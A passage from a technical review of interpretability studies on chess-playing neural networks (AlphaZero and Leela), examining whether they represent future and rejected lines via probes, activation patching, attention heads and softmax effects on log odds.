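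They checked the method on puzzles that people had sorted by strategic theme, such as open files or an active king. For each theme, they found a vector from some of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. In the last layer of the network's body, the inequalities held 92% of the time, whereas a random vector would satisfy about half of them.

They then looked for unlabeled concepts in 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's own games where the final network preferred a different move from an earlier version rated 75 points lower. They tested whether example positions could teach each concept to a much weaker version of AlphaZero, and discarded the 97.6% of vectors that failed. In a second test, they removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors because AlphaZero's games did not represent them better than human games did.

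Four grandmasters took part in the final experiment: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved a set of puzzles that exemplified three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles, and then solved new ones for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The version of the study published in 2025 gives these results, without names:

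| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% to 47%. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Nobody practiced on unrelated AlphaZero puzzles for comparison, so the grandmasters may have just learned to expect strange moves, a possibility that Schut and colleagues raise. Their improvement is evidence that people can learn from the engine's plans. But the analysis they studied came from searches of up to 10,000 simulations, so the improvement doesn't show what the network computes in a single pass.

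Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, took the same contrast to an older, convolutional Leela network. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Poupart's version works on pairs. One member joins the activations *h* from the starting position *s*₀ to those from a later position in the best line, and the other joins the same starting activations to those from an inferior line:

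$$h^+ = [\,h(s_0);\,h(s_t^+)\,], \qquad h^- = [\,h(s_0);\,h(s_t^-)\,]$$

The dictionary has two parts, *c* for what the lines share and *d* for what sets them apart. Training adds the penalty

$$\lVert c^+-c^-\rVert_1 + \lVert d^+\odot d^-\rVert_1$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term pushes the shared features to be equal in both lines, and the second discourages any *d* feature from being active in both.

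The separation was poor. Poupart trained a probe to identify from the features whether a position came from the best line. When it answered yes, it was right 57.5% of the time using the *d* features and 54.1% using the *c* features, which were supposed to contain no difference. (Poupart's text ranks the two in the opposite order to the reported scores.) With all the features, it was right 58.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if both types of line were equally common. Poupart also shows features that seem to respond to rook threats and piece safety, but selected these examples by hand.

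### The rejected line as an input

These contrasts can identify a specific drawback of a rejected move that emerges several moves later, as one of the grandmasters' puzzles illustrates. The grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3 at once. AlphaZero rejects that move and first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but White is lost if the pawn has not advanced.

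Schut and colleagues' method contrasts the two plans by playing out both and running the network on each new position. In one of these positions, the bishop has gone straight to e3 and the pawn has not advanced. The network's activations will differ from those on the other plan's board, and a suitable vector *v* will pick up the difference. But the search made the rejected move and supplied the resulting position. The input also includes the seven preceding positions, so after a few moves it contains the rejected line from its first move onwards.

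A network should be able to distinguish good positions from bad ones when it receives them as input, because training the value head requires it. The contrastive methods add some detail about which features of a position might explain the network's evaluation. They don't show that the network had computed anything about the rejected line before anyone played it out.

In Poupart's case the algebra makes this plain. The starting position's activations are the same in both members of a pair, so they cancel:

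$$h^+-h^- = [\,0;\;h(s_t^+)-h(s_t^-)\,]$$

All of the difference between the good line and the bad one comes from the later positions. The starting activations cancel out, whatever they contain about either line.

In one experiment, Schut and colleagues added a small amount of each strategic theme's vector to the network's activations on the starting positions of puzzles on that theme. The policy head then chose the right move more often, and the vectors that had done best in the earlier test helped most. So a vector learned from later positions can influence the choice of the first move. However, each vector stands for a whole theme, and adding it may raise or lower the logits of many moves at once. The experiment doesn't show whether the network had followed any particular line, let alone one it rejected.

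Testing whether a network represents a rejected line without being shown it would require a different design. The network would run once, only on the position where the search starts, and the search would only supply the correct answers. A probe would then have to predict from those activations what happens after a given rejected move, such as which piece the opponent captures in reply. Its predictions would have to differ between rejected moves in the same position, because otherwise a single fact, such as a mate threat, could explain its success. It would also have to outperform the same probe on an untrained network.

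McGrath and colleagues' probes meet the first of these conditions, but only for simple facts about the next move or two. They could not release AlphaZero's networks, and later researchers have mostly studied Leela, whose networks anyone can download. Jenner and colleagues trained probes to predict specific future moves from the starting position alone, but only for the line that Leela chooses. More recent work has looked for sparse features that correspond to single moves.

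## What does Leela represent about the moves that follow its choice?

Researchers must know which future move to look for before they can find it inside a network. Jenner and colleagues therefore selected chess puzzles with a single best line of play that Leela finds, so their experiments cover only moves that Leela chooses. The results are still relevant to rejected moves because they show where the network represents a line of play and how the end of that line affects the choice of the first move. If Leela also works out the lines it rejects, it probably uses some of the same parts of the network.

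### Puzzles with a single line

The team started from 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess. In each of them, only one move keeps the player's advantage, and the database supplies the principal variation, which had to be at least three moves long. Leela had to give each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at least 50%. The far weaker network with 390,000 parameters had to give each of them 10% or less, and the opponent's reply at least 50%. These conditions left 22,500 puzzles. (Sandmann and colleagues and Cruz, who built on the published code, list stricter thresholds for the weak network: 5% for the first move and 70% for the reply.)

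The puzzle with the knight move to g6 shows why these conditions matter. Black's king stands on h8 and White's queen covers g8, so Black's only answer to the check is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file for the rook to give mate. The weak network must fail to find the knight move, because otherwise a simple rule might be enough to find it. The reply must be obvious because, if Black had two good answers, the 3rd move would depend on Black's choice and there would be no single square to examine.

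The selection also makes the effects larger. In a forum post about the study, Jenner recalls that early results on less filtered puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once the team removed the puzzles that the weak network could solve. The remaining 2.5% are a sensible place to look for look-ahead, but a poor guide to how often Leela uses it. Jenner adds that the same mechanisms seemed much rarer in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones.

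### The square where the rook will land

For activation patching, the team needed a version of each puzzle in which the knight move fails for a reason that the weak network overlooks. They discarded altered boards that lowered the knight move's log odds in the weak network by more than 0.2. They also discarded boards that clearly improved the player's position, raising the win probability minus the loss probability by more than 0.1. On such a board, the knight move may lose probability only because another move has become very strong, for instance if White can now take the opponent's queen. For each puzzle, they picked the remaining board that changed the weak network's move probabilities the least.

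In the example, the altered board differs from the original only on h6, which is now occupied. The mate no longer works, because h6 lies between the rook on h4 and the king on h8. The knight move looks as attractive as before, but it now just loses a knight.

When the team replaced the vector of one square at a time, the most important square was h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The team expected the effects at h6 and g6 from the design of the network, because the two boards differ only at h6 and the policy head uses g6's vector to compute the knight move's number. They did not expect the effect at h4, where the rook will land two moves later.

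The same sequence appears in the averages over all the puzzles. Patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88. The strongest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the 1st move's target, averaged 0.55. This is a demanding comparison because the team chose the strongest of about 61 squares after seeing the results, but had fixed the 3rd move's target in advance.

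The natural interpretation is that the original vector at h4 marked it as a square where the rook gives mate, and the replacement did not, but patching doesn't show what the original vector contained.

Jenner also told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. The team could explain many of these cases after looking at each one, though he conceded that this might not convince readers. In the other puzzles the effect was often large, with the probability of the best move falling from 50% or 60% to about 10%.

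Jenner and colleagues got similar results from the value head. When they measured the log odds of a win instead of those of the correct move, the target square of the 3rd move again stood out in the middle layers. Information about the rook's arrival on h4 therefore affects Leela's evaluation of the position as well as its choice of move.

### Routes into and out of h4

Information has to move from h4 to g6 before the last layer for the rook's mate to count in the knight move's favor. To find the route, the team patched the output of one attention head at a time. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. Its layer also fits, because h4 matters most around layers 10 and 11, and g6 matters most after layer 12.

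Jenner and colleagues describe the attention head L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. One of its 4,096 attention weights sets how much information flows from h4 to g6. The corresponding weight was the head's largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

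This is a large effect for a change to a single number, and it is hard to attribute to general damage. But in almost nine in ten puzzles, the cut causes a drop of less than 1.5. Some of these puzzles may not involve look-ahead, and in others the information may take a different route. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela fails to solve and found that the head L13H3 acts as a partial backup for L12H12.

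The third experiment was about what a rook would do on h4. Jenner and colleagues inspected attention tables by hand and found heads that link squares the way a particular piece moves. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They set aside kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, whose moves and captures seem to involve different heads. Queens have few heads of their own, and the network probably combines rook and bishop heads for them.

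If Leela examines the rook's effect on h4, the rook heads are a likely place for it, since they can carry information from h4 along the file to the king on h8. The team blocked this by zeroing every weight that takes information out of h4 in all 29 rook heads. They left only the link to d4, where the rook now stands, so that the network could still represent the rook's move but not its consequences. For a 3rd move by a knight or a bishop, they did the same with the knight or bishop heads. They used only puzzles whose principal variation continues after the 3rd move, so that there was something left to work out. (The g6 puzzle ends with the 3rd move, so it illustrates the method but was not part of the test.)

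In 60% of these puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads of the other two piece types or the flow out of a random square had little effect. These controls are essential because, for a rook move, the main intervention removes about 1,800 weights, far more than the single weight in L12H12. They show that the damage depends on both the square and the type of piece. But Jenner and colleagues expect the rook heads to do many simpler jobs besides look-ahead, and the controls can't rule out that disturbing those causes some of the loss.

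### Reading the 3rd move from the activations

The interventions show that the 3rd move's target square matters. To check whether the network's activations identify that square, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modeled on the way L12H12 scores pairs of squares. If *h* with a subscript is the 768-number vector of a square after a given layer, *t*₁ is the target square of the 1st move and *t*₃ that of the 3rd, the probe computes

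$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}\, U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

The matrices *U* and *V* each compress a vector from 768 numbers to 32. The probe multiplies the two short vectors to get a score for square *y*, does this for all 64 squares, and turns the scores into probabilities. The term *c* is a learned constant. In the example, the experimenter enters g6 as *t*₁, and the probe is right if h4 gets the highest score. A second probe of the same form then predicts the 3rd move's source square (d4 in the example) from its target square.

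The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose with each layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe on an untrained copy of Leela reached 15%. A random guess would be right 1 time in 64 (1.6%), so some of the answers follow from the layout of the board, but the trained network adds most of the information. Sandmann and colleagues independently repeated the test on 23,601 solved puzzles, using the original network with its full game history, and got 90%.

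The probe's main weakness is that it finds only correlations, and the interventions make up for this. The probe also makes up for a weakness in the interventions. As Jenner told Filan, it takes interpretation to connect the interventions to future moves, whereas the probe is plainly about them. The study's strength is that both methods identify the same square.

The probe could also be useful for studying rejected moves. It takes the first move's target square as input, and the formula doesn't require that move to be the one Leela plays. An experimenter could enter the target square of a rejected move and check whether the probe predicts a sensible follow-up. Jenner and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on moves that Leela chose, though Sandmann and colleagues later applied the idea to winning moves that Leela misses.

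### The 5th and 7th moves

Leela's look-ahead extends further than the 3rd move, but it weakens with distance and depends heavily on where the pieces land. Cruz sorted the puzzles by their sequence of target squares, giving each new square the next number. The g6 puzzle is a 112 because the knight and the pawn both land on square 1 (g6) and the rook lands on square 2 (h4). In a 123 puzzle, all three moves go to different squares. Cruz analyzed only groups with at least 50 puzzles.

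Patching the target square of the last move gave a consistent order. In the table, A, B and C stand for the target squares of the last three moves, and different letters mean different squares.

| Last three moves | What happens | Groups with 3 and 5 moves | Effect of patching C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, C | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 112, 11223 | Strong |
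| A, B, C | All three moves land on different squares | 123, 11234 | Moderate |
| A, C, C | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 122, 11233 | Weak |

The order is the same for the 3rd and the 5th move. For the 7th move, which is the player's fourth, it holds only partly, and the effects are small. A probe for the 7th move's target square also did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. This seems to be about the limit of what Leela represents in these puzzles. Cruz had only 2,200 puzzles with 7 moves and had to relax the filters to get that many, for instance by letting the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20%.

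L12H12 is also involved in longer lines. In 11223 puzzles, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of both the 1st and the 3rd move. A head that had learned only one kind of two-turn combination wouldn't be expected to do this, so the result suggests a mechanism that works at several distances. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in mate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. In the 122 and 123 groups, patching any single head had no strong effect. Some groups don't fit the pattern. In 12334 puzzles, for example, Cruz expected L12H12 to draw on the 5th move's square but found that it mostly used the 3rd move's.

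The evidence is weakest for the opponent's moves. Cruz's probes identified the squares of the 2nd and 4th moves with high accuracy, although they were less accurate for the 4th than for the 5th. But patching the opponent's squares had no significant effect of its own in any group. Jenner and colleagues had already found this for the 2nd move and offered two explanations. The reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may need little computation to find it. And losing information about the opponent's best reply doesn't make the network rate the player's 1st move any lower.

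Another limit of patching is that it can detect only information that differs between the original and the altered board. In the g6 puzzle, Black takes the knight with the pawn on both boards, because the change on h6 affects only what happens afterwards. If Leela represents the capture the same way on both boards, swapping the vectors changes nothing, even if the network relies heavily on that representation.

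This gap matters especially for rejected moves, since most bad moves are bad because of the opponent's reply. In the puzzles, the reply is a step towards the player's win, and the experiments don't cover replies that refute a move. To test those, a researcher would have to look for the opposite effect. If Leela rejects a move because it represents the refutation, disturbing the refutation's square should make the move more probable.

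### Calculation or a well-learned pattern?

A commenter on the forum post by Jenner and colleagues proposed that Leela recognizes patterns that span several moves, without looking ahead. Early in training, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as that the move is bad if Black has a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. With enough exceptions, the network would solve the puzzle without going through the moves. The commenter said they would play this combination instantly in a fast game, checking the conditions but not calculating.

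Such a network could produce the same experimental results. It has to check whether h4 is available, so disturbing h4 would weaken the network's preference for the knight move. The result of the check has to reach g6, so cutting that route would have a similar effect. A probe could find h4 because the pattern includes it. The commenter argues that these methods can't distinguish the two explanations even in principle, since they show that the information is present but not how it got there.

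The explanations would predict different moves in unfamiliar positions. Suppose no training game had contained a bishop that drops back to block this kind of mate. A network that relies on patterns would still play the knight move. One that goes through the moves could combine what it has learned about bishops and about blocking checks, and would reject the knight move.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between a pattern and a general algorithm. A network could learn the rule for exactly these squares, or one that also covers the mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave the h-file, so it doesn't really protect g6 against any piece. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, and cites the attention heads as the main evidence that it uses the same machinery for future moves in many kinds of position.

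The commenter disagreed, arguing that some points in that range are clearly pattern recognition and would still produce the same observations. As a test, the commenter suggested training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, but leaving one tactical theme out of the mate examples. A network that looks ahead should still recognize mates with that theme, since it can find the moves and evaluate the final position. Jenner expected the network to succeed for a narrow theme but was unsure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. He added that it might succeed simply because the two predictions share most of the network. The commenter later tried a related test on Leela's win probabilities in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

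Cruz found that Leela reuses L12H12 for the 3rd and 5th moves, which favors a general mechanism. But Leela also treats mates, captures and quiet continuations differently, which looks more like a collection of specialized mechanisms. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a different network, a chess transformer with 270 million parameters, and tested it on positions very unlike those in its training data. It consistently chose legal moves and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, it adapted its strategy to some degree but played worse than programs that use explicit search. This is roughly what we would expect if Jenner's middle position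 is right. But the tests measure only how well the network plays, and a network that relied on a large stock of flexible patterns might do equally well.

On either account, the knight move's number depends on whether the rook can mate on h4, not only on how the move looks now. The accounts differ on rejected moves. If Leela relies on patterns, a rejected move's number should depend on what can follow it when the move resembles a common combination, but not when it is unusual. If Leela uses a more general mechanism, this should be true of almost any candidate move.

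### A set of puzzles full of sacrifices

The 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original Lichess puzzles, usually because the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues suspect that the weak network has particular trouble with sacrifices, so removing the puzzles it solves leaves a larger share that involve them.

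They therefore analysed the other 17%, about 3,800 puzzles, separately, and found that almost all the effects were weaker. Patching the 3rd move's target square and blocking the piece-movement heads still gave broadly similar results. In L12H12, however, zeroing the one weight that links the 3rd move's square to the 1st did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The team also checked whether the head sends the information to the square of the opponent's reply instead, and found an even smaller effect.

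The clearest evidence for look-ahead comes mainly from one type of combination, which matches Cruz's finding that L12H12 matters most in the 112 group. Most candidate moves in an ordinary game are not sacrifices, so if Leela works out what follows them, it probably doesn't do so mainly through L12H12.

### One line of play

Jenner and colleagues state that they studied look-ahead along a single line and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Their main measure couldn't have revealed a comparison, because a move's log odds also change when only a rival move's logit does. They used only puzzles that Leela solves, since these have one correct continuation to look for, while a network that gets a puzzle wrong could be following any of many incorrect lines. Cruz later took a step toward studying several lines by using positions in which Leela has no clear preference between two moves.

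In the forum post, Jenner writes that he strongly suspects Leela sometimes compares several lines, but that the evidence is anecdotal and was hard to turn into systematic experiments. He also describes how Leela could look ahead without comparing lines. It might follow only the most promising line and, if that line turns out badly, fall back on a move that generally looks safe. In that case, Leela would have worked out the consequences of the move it rejects, but not those of the move it plays.

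## When two moves look equally good, does Leela work out both lines?

Cruz searched for positions in which Leela splits most of its probability between two first moves and strongly favors one continuation after each, because a puzzle with a single winning line has no second line to study. In these positions, a researcher knows which future moves to look for in both lines, and Leela rejects one of the two first moves.

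### One puzzle in 6,700

Cruz started with all 4,062,423 puzzles in the Lichess database and looked for positions with two lines of play. We can call them A and B, where A starts with the move that Leela rates higher. A puzzle had to meet these conditions:

- Leela gives each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives one reply at least 70%, and after that reply it gives one follow-up at least 70%.
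- One of the lines is the puzzle's principal variation, which is exactly three moves long and doesn't end in mate.
- The two first moves and the two follow-ups land on four different squares.
- The puzzle passes the same weak-network filter as in the single-line experiments.

The 70% thresholds ensure that each first move leads to one line, so each follow-up has a single square to examine. Cruz left out mates because Leela seemed to behave differently whenever a mate on the 3rd move was a likely option, even if it wasn't the most likely. The four separate squares let an experimenter disturb one line without directly touching the other. They also exclude transpositions, in which the two lines contain the same two moves in the opposite order. In a transposition, B's follow-up is A's first move, so disturbing B's follow-up could affect A for that reason alone.

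Only 609 puzzles were left, about one in 6,700.

The two first moves in these positions are tied only in Leela's output. Each Lichess puzzle has just one move that keeps the player's advantage, so one of the two is a mistake. In an example that Cruz shows, Leela prefers the mistake. Even two moves at 70% and 30% would count as tied, and Cruz notes that the two probabilities differ noticeably in about half to two thirds of the puzzles.

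For activation patching, Cruz needed altered boards on which both first moves were still legal but Leela rated them much lower. If an alteration spoiled only line B, patches from the altered board would tend to hurt B and help A at many squares. An alteration that spoils both lines doesn't have this bias, so a patch that favors A has probably damaged something specific to B. But one added pawn or shifted piece then has to spoil both lines. This is easier when the lines share something, such as a piece that both depend on, so the method probably favors positions with related lines.

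### Disturbing one line helps the other

Cruz grouped the puzzles by their sequence of target squares, as in the single-line experiments, and plotted four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, which together make up 267 of the 609. Two of the groups are smaller than the 50-puzzle minimum Cruz had set for single lines. The group of 71 is labeled 123425, meaning that line A lands on squares 1, 2 and 3 and line B on squares 4, 2 and 5, so the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines.

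When Cruz patched the target square of B's first move, the log odds of A's first move consistently rose, and by a lot. Patching the target square of B's follow-up often raised them too, even though that move comes two moves later. Both results held with A and B swapped. Cruz reports that disturbing the squares of one line often makes Leela switch to the other. Filan had suggested looking for a similar outcome in a position with two routes to mate.

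The effects varied between groups and were smaller than in puzzles with a single line. They were especially strong where the attention head L12H12, which carries information from a later move's square to an earlier move's, has the most influence.

Cruz then tested L12H12 itself by zeroing four of its links one at a time. Two of these links stay within a line, running from each line's follow-up to its own first move. The other two cross over, running from each line's follow-up to the other line's first move. The results indicated that the head mostly carries information within each line. The crossed links had no significant role, and Cruz concludes that the head processes the two lines independently.

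Information about line B can change the logit of A's first move only if attention carries it to one of that move's two squares. A crossed link in L12H12 would be an obvious route. Its absence is only modest evidence that the network doesn't compare the lines, since it could still do so in the two remaining layers, which have 48 heads.

### Positions with two mates

The attention head L12H12 seems to favor mating lines even when Leela doesn't. Cruz noticed that when the correct line ended in mate but Leela ranked another move higher, the head still attended mainly to the squares of the mating line. This suggested a further test on positions where Leela's two most probable moves are both sacrifices that force mate on the 3rd move.

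None of the four million puzzles contained such a position. Cruz suggests that these positions may be so rare that none appeared in Leela's training. A simpler explanation is that the database only includes puzzles with one winning move, so it would exclude these positions however common they were.

Cruz therefore constructed some by hand. In one, the player can sacrifice a piece on f7 and then mate on g8, or sacrifice a piece on d7 and then mate on c8. Leela at first chose neither, and L12H12 attended weakly, but mainly to the squares of the two mating lines. After Cruz changed the position to make some competing rook moves less attractive, Leela preferred the mates, and the head attended to the same squares much more strongly.

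As expected, L12H12 linked g8 to f7 and c8 to d7. But it also linked each line's mating square to the other line's first-move square. Cruz interprets these crossed links as a sign of a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines.

The crossed links may have a simpler cause. Both mates are against the same king, and both mating squares are on the same rank. A head that had learned to link any mating square to any promising sacrifice nearby would produce all four links without distinguishing the lines. If the head is comparing the two lines, a strong mate on g8 should count against the sacrifice on d7, so the link from g8 to d7 should lower that move's logit. If the link raises it, the head is more likely adding up signs of mate. The positions are also few, artificial and hard for Leela, so the head may behave differently in ordinary play.

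Cruz also found ten existing puzzles in which the same first move and reply allow two different mates. In the puzzle where L12H12 had the largest effect, both mating squares added support for the first move, although the head's contribution was still fairly small. This is some evidence that Leela can use more than one follow-up to the same move.

### What the softmax does by itself

Suppose that moves A and B each have a probability of 45%, and all other moves share the remaining 10%. A patch lowers B's logit by 1 and changes no other logit. B's weight in the softmax then shrinks by a factor of *e*, from 45 to about 16.6. The weights now add up to 45 + 16.6 + 10 = 71.6, so A's probability rises to 45/71.6, or about 63%. A's log odds rise from −0.20 to 0.53, a gain of 0.73, although A's own logit hasn't changed.

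More generally, if B has probability *p* and the other moves share *r*, lowering B's logit by *d* raises A's log odds by

$$\ln\frac{p + r}{p\,e^{-d} + r}$$

while B's own log odds fall by exactly *d*. With *d* = 1, three different starting points give these results:

| Before: A / B / others | After: A / B / others | A's gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 45% / 45% / 10% | 63% / 23% / 14% | 0.73 |
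| 60% / 30% / 10% | 74% / 14% / 12% | 0.64 |
| 90% / 3% / 7% | 92% / 1% / 7% | 0.21 |

The side effect is largest when B is A's only serious rival, and this is the kind of position that Cruz selected.

The problem arises because log odds measure one option against all the others combined, as *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) explains for image classifiers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about the same problem in language models. They add that raising an answer's logit and lowering its rivals' logits probably involve different mechanisms, so it may be better to track the two separately.

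The formula also helps explain why Cruz found smaller effects than in single-line puzzles. Cruz attributes this largely to the odds being split between two moves. That would explain smaller gains, since in the 45/45/10 example A's log odds can't rise by more than 1.70, however far B falls. But it doesn't explain smaller losses, because B's log odds fall by the full *d* whatever its starting probability. Any smaller losses need another cause, possibly the exclusion of mates, since L12H12 matters most in mating lines.

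### Which results survive

The softmax can fully account for the effect of patching B's first move. In the single-line experiments, the first move's target square had most of its influence in the late layers. After the last attention layer, a patch on that square can't reach A's logit, because B's target square is neither of A's two squares. The selection rules out a shared target square, and B can't land on A's source square because one of the player's own pieces stands there. At that depth, the whole gain for A must come from the softmax, and a network that scored every move in isolation would show the same gain. An earlier patch could still affect A's logit through attention, but we can't determine from the log odds whether it does.

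Patching B's follow-up is more informative, even though the softmax contributes here too. The softmax can shift probability to A only if the patch changes some logit. The patch most likely lowers B's logit, because the square of B's follow-up no longer holds the right information. If Leela compares the lines, A's logit might also rise because B has become weaker. In both cases, Leela has used information about B's follow-up to choose between A and B.

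General damage to the network would not have this effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that indiscriminate damage brings the output closer to a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. With 30 legal moves, that would pull both A and B from about 45% towards 3% and lower A's log odds, whereas in Cruz's experiment A's log odds often rose.

The third-move result therefore supports the view that a close second choice gets a score that depends on its own continuation, which would mean Leela works out at least some consequences of the move it rejects. The links within each line in L12H12 also support this view, since they carry information about each follow-up back to the first move of that line. A comparison between the two moves would explain the data equally well, but the data don't require one.

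Leela may also work out lines that start with inferior moves. The single-line experiments followed only correct lines, whereas one of Cruz's two lines always starts with an inferior move. If disturbing that line's follow-up lowers the inferior move's score, Leela looks ahead after bad moves as well as good ones. The averages don't show whether this happens, because they combine puzzles where line A is correct with puzzles where line B is, and the effect could come mostly from the correct lines. Splitting the same puzzles by which line is correct would answer the question.

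The softmax can't explain the crossed links in the double-mate positions, because it acts only at the output and the links are inside the network. These links are the only result in Cruz's study that suggests an interaction between lines before the output, but it is still unclear whether they make the two lines compete.

### Reading the logits

Raw logits would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could patch the square of B's follow-up and record the logits of A, B and several moves unrelated to either line. If Leela scores A and B separately, B's logit should fall and A's should not change relative to those of the unrelated moves. If Leela compares A and B internally, A's logit should rise relative to those of the unrelated moves.

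The unrelated moves are necessary because only differences between logits affect the output, so a rise in A's logit alone might mean nothing. With the unrelated moves as a reference, even the ordinary probabilities are sufficient, since

$$\ln\frac{p_A}{p_C} = z_A - z_C$$

for any third move C. In the 45/45/10 example, A rises from 45% to 63% and the other moves rise from 10% to 14%. A is 4.5 times as probable as all of them together both before and after, which reveals that A's own score hasn't changed. Log odds discard this information, because they combine B with all the unrelated moves. Cruz's patching runs would be enough for this test if the full list of probabilities were available for each one.

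Lin and colleagues published such logits for the position in which the newer Leela network BT4 misses a mate on h7. They suppressed an internal feature that registers White's own pawn on g2. BT4 then chose the mate, with the following changes:

| Move | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (mate) | 2.04 | 3.53 | 28.8% | 90.6% |
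| Pawn takes g7 | 2.26 | −0.79 | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

The mate's log odds rose by about 3.17, with 1.49 coming from the rise in its own logit and 1.68 from the decline of its competitors. That decline alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 68%. Anyone who looked only at the probabilities could then have concluded that BT4 scored the mate much higher than before, even though its logit would not have changed.

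In this case BT4 did rate the mate higher. The moves not listed in the table had a combined probability of 9.3% before the intervention and 7.9% after it. The mate went from about 3 times to about 11 times as probable as those moves combined, so its logit rose by about 1.3 relative to theirs.

Lin and colleagues disturbed information about a pawn, which could affect each of the three moves directly, so this result isn't evidence that BT4 compares them. They trace part of the change to whether White's queen on h3 appears protected, and both queen moves start from that square. A test for comparison would have to weaken one move through something that matters only to that move, such as the square of its follow-up.

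Even then, a rise in A's logit relative to the unrelated moves would not be conclusive, since the square of B's follow-up might matter to A for another reason, such as an opponent's piece needing it to defend against A. The evidence would be more convincing if A rose by a similar amount whether the experimenter weakened B by patching its follow-up, cutting its link in L12H12, or disturbing its first move in an early layer.

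The experimenter could also patch in the opposite direction, by running the network on the altered board, where both lines fail, and restoring only the vector for B's follow-up from the original board. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the usual direction tests whether information is necessary for a result, and the opposite direction tests whether it is sufficient. If Leela scores the moves separately, the restored vector should raise B's logit and leave A's unchanged. If it compares them, A's logit should fall.

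### Moves that are far behind

In Cruz's puzzles, B has at least 30%, so A has at most 70%. The logits of the two first moves therefore differ by at most ln(70/30), or 0.85. If the favorite has 90% and another move has 3%, their logits differ by ln(90/3), or 3.4. Most of the moves that Leela rejects in an ordinary game are much further behind the favorite than any that Cruz tested.

Whether the result extends to them depends on which moves Leela works out. It might look at the follow-ups of almost every candidate move, in which case near-ties are just the positions where this is easiest to detect. Or it might use a quick impression to pick one or two promising moves and work out only those. Cruz's selection would then have favored positions where Leela works out two lines, and a move at 3% might have no line at all. A move can also end up at 3% because Leela worked it out and found a strong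 reply. The near-ties can't distinguish between these cases.

There is some evidence that a move's score can depend on its follow-up even when the move is far from Leela's choice. Sandmann and colleagues describe a puzzle in which Leela gives only 5.8% probability to the correct move, the start of a forced mate. When they zeroed the move's link in L12H12, the probability fell to 1.0%. But this was the best move on the board, and it had been Leela's top choice in a middle layer. A weak move with the same 5.8% may have got that probability without any look-ahead.

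Testing such weak moves requires a different measure, because the favorite's log odds barely react to them, as the last row of the first table shows. A weak move's own log odds are sensitive to changes in its logit, but they also depend on the favorite's logit. In the position with A at 90%, B at 3% and the rest at 7%, if A's logit rises by 1, B's log odds fall by 0.95, although B's own logit hasn't changed. The softmax can therefore make a clearly rejected move look worse when only the favorite has become stronger, just as it can make the chosen move in a near-tie look better when only its rival has become weaker.

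Comparing B's logit with those of other weak moves avoids both problems. Logits can also reveal components that push down a move that is already improbable. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, recommends logits partly for this reason. After the softmax, an option the model has pushed down can look the same as one it has merely not favored, because both probabilities are close to zero.

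A researcher could start with Cruz's dataset, where positions range from nearly equal probabilities to clear preferences. They could sort the positions by the gap between the two moves' probabilities and measure how much B's logit depends on its follow-up at each gap. If the dependence stays constant as the gap grows from 0 to 0.85, it becomes more plausible that the dependence continues at larger gaps. If it shrinks quickly, Leela probably works out only the moves that are close to being chosen.

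## Do competing moves rely on the same internal features?

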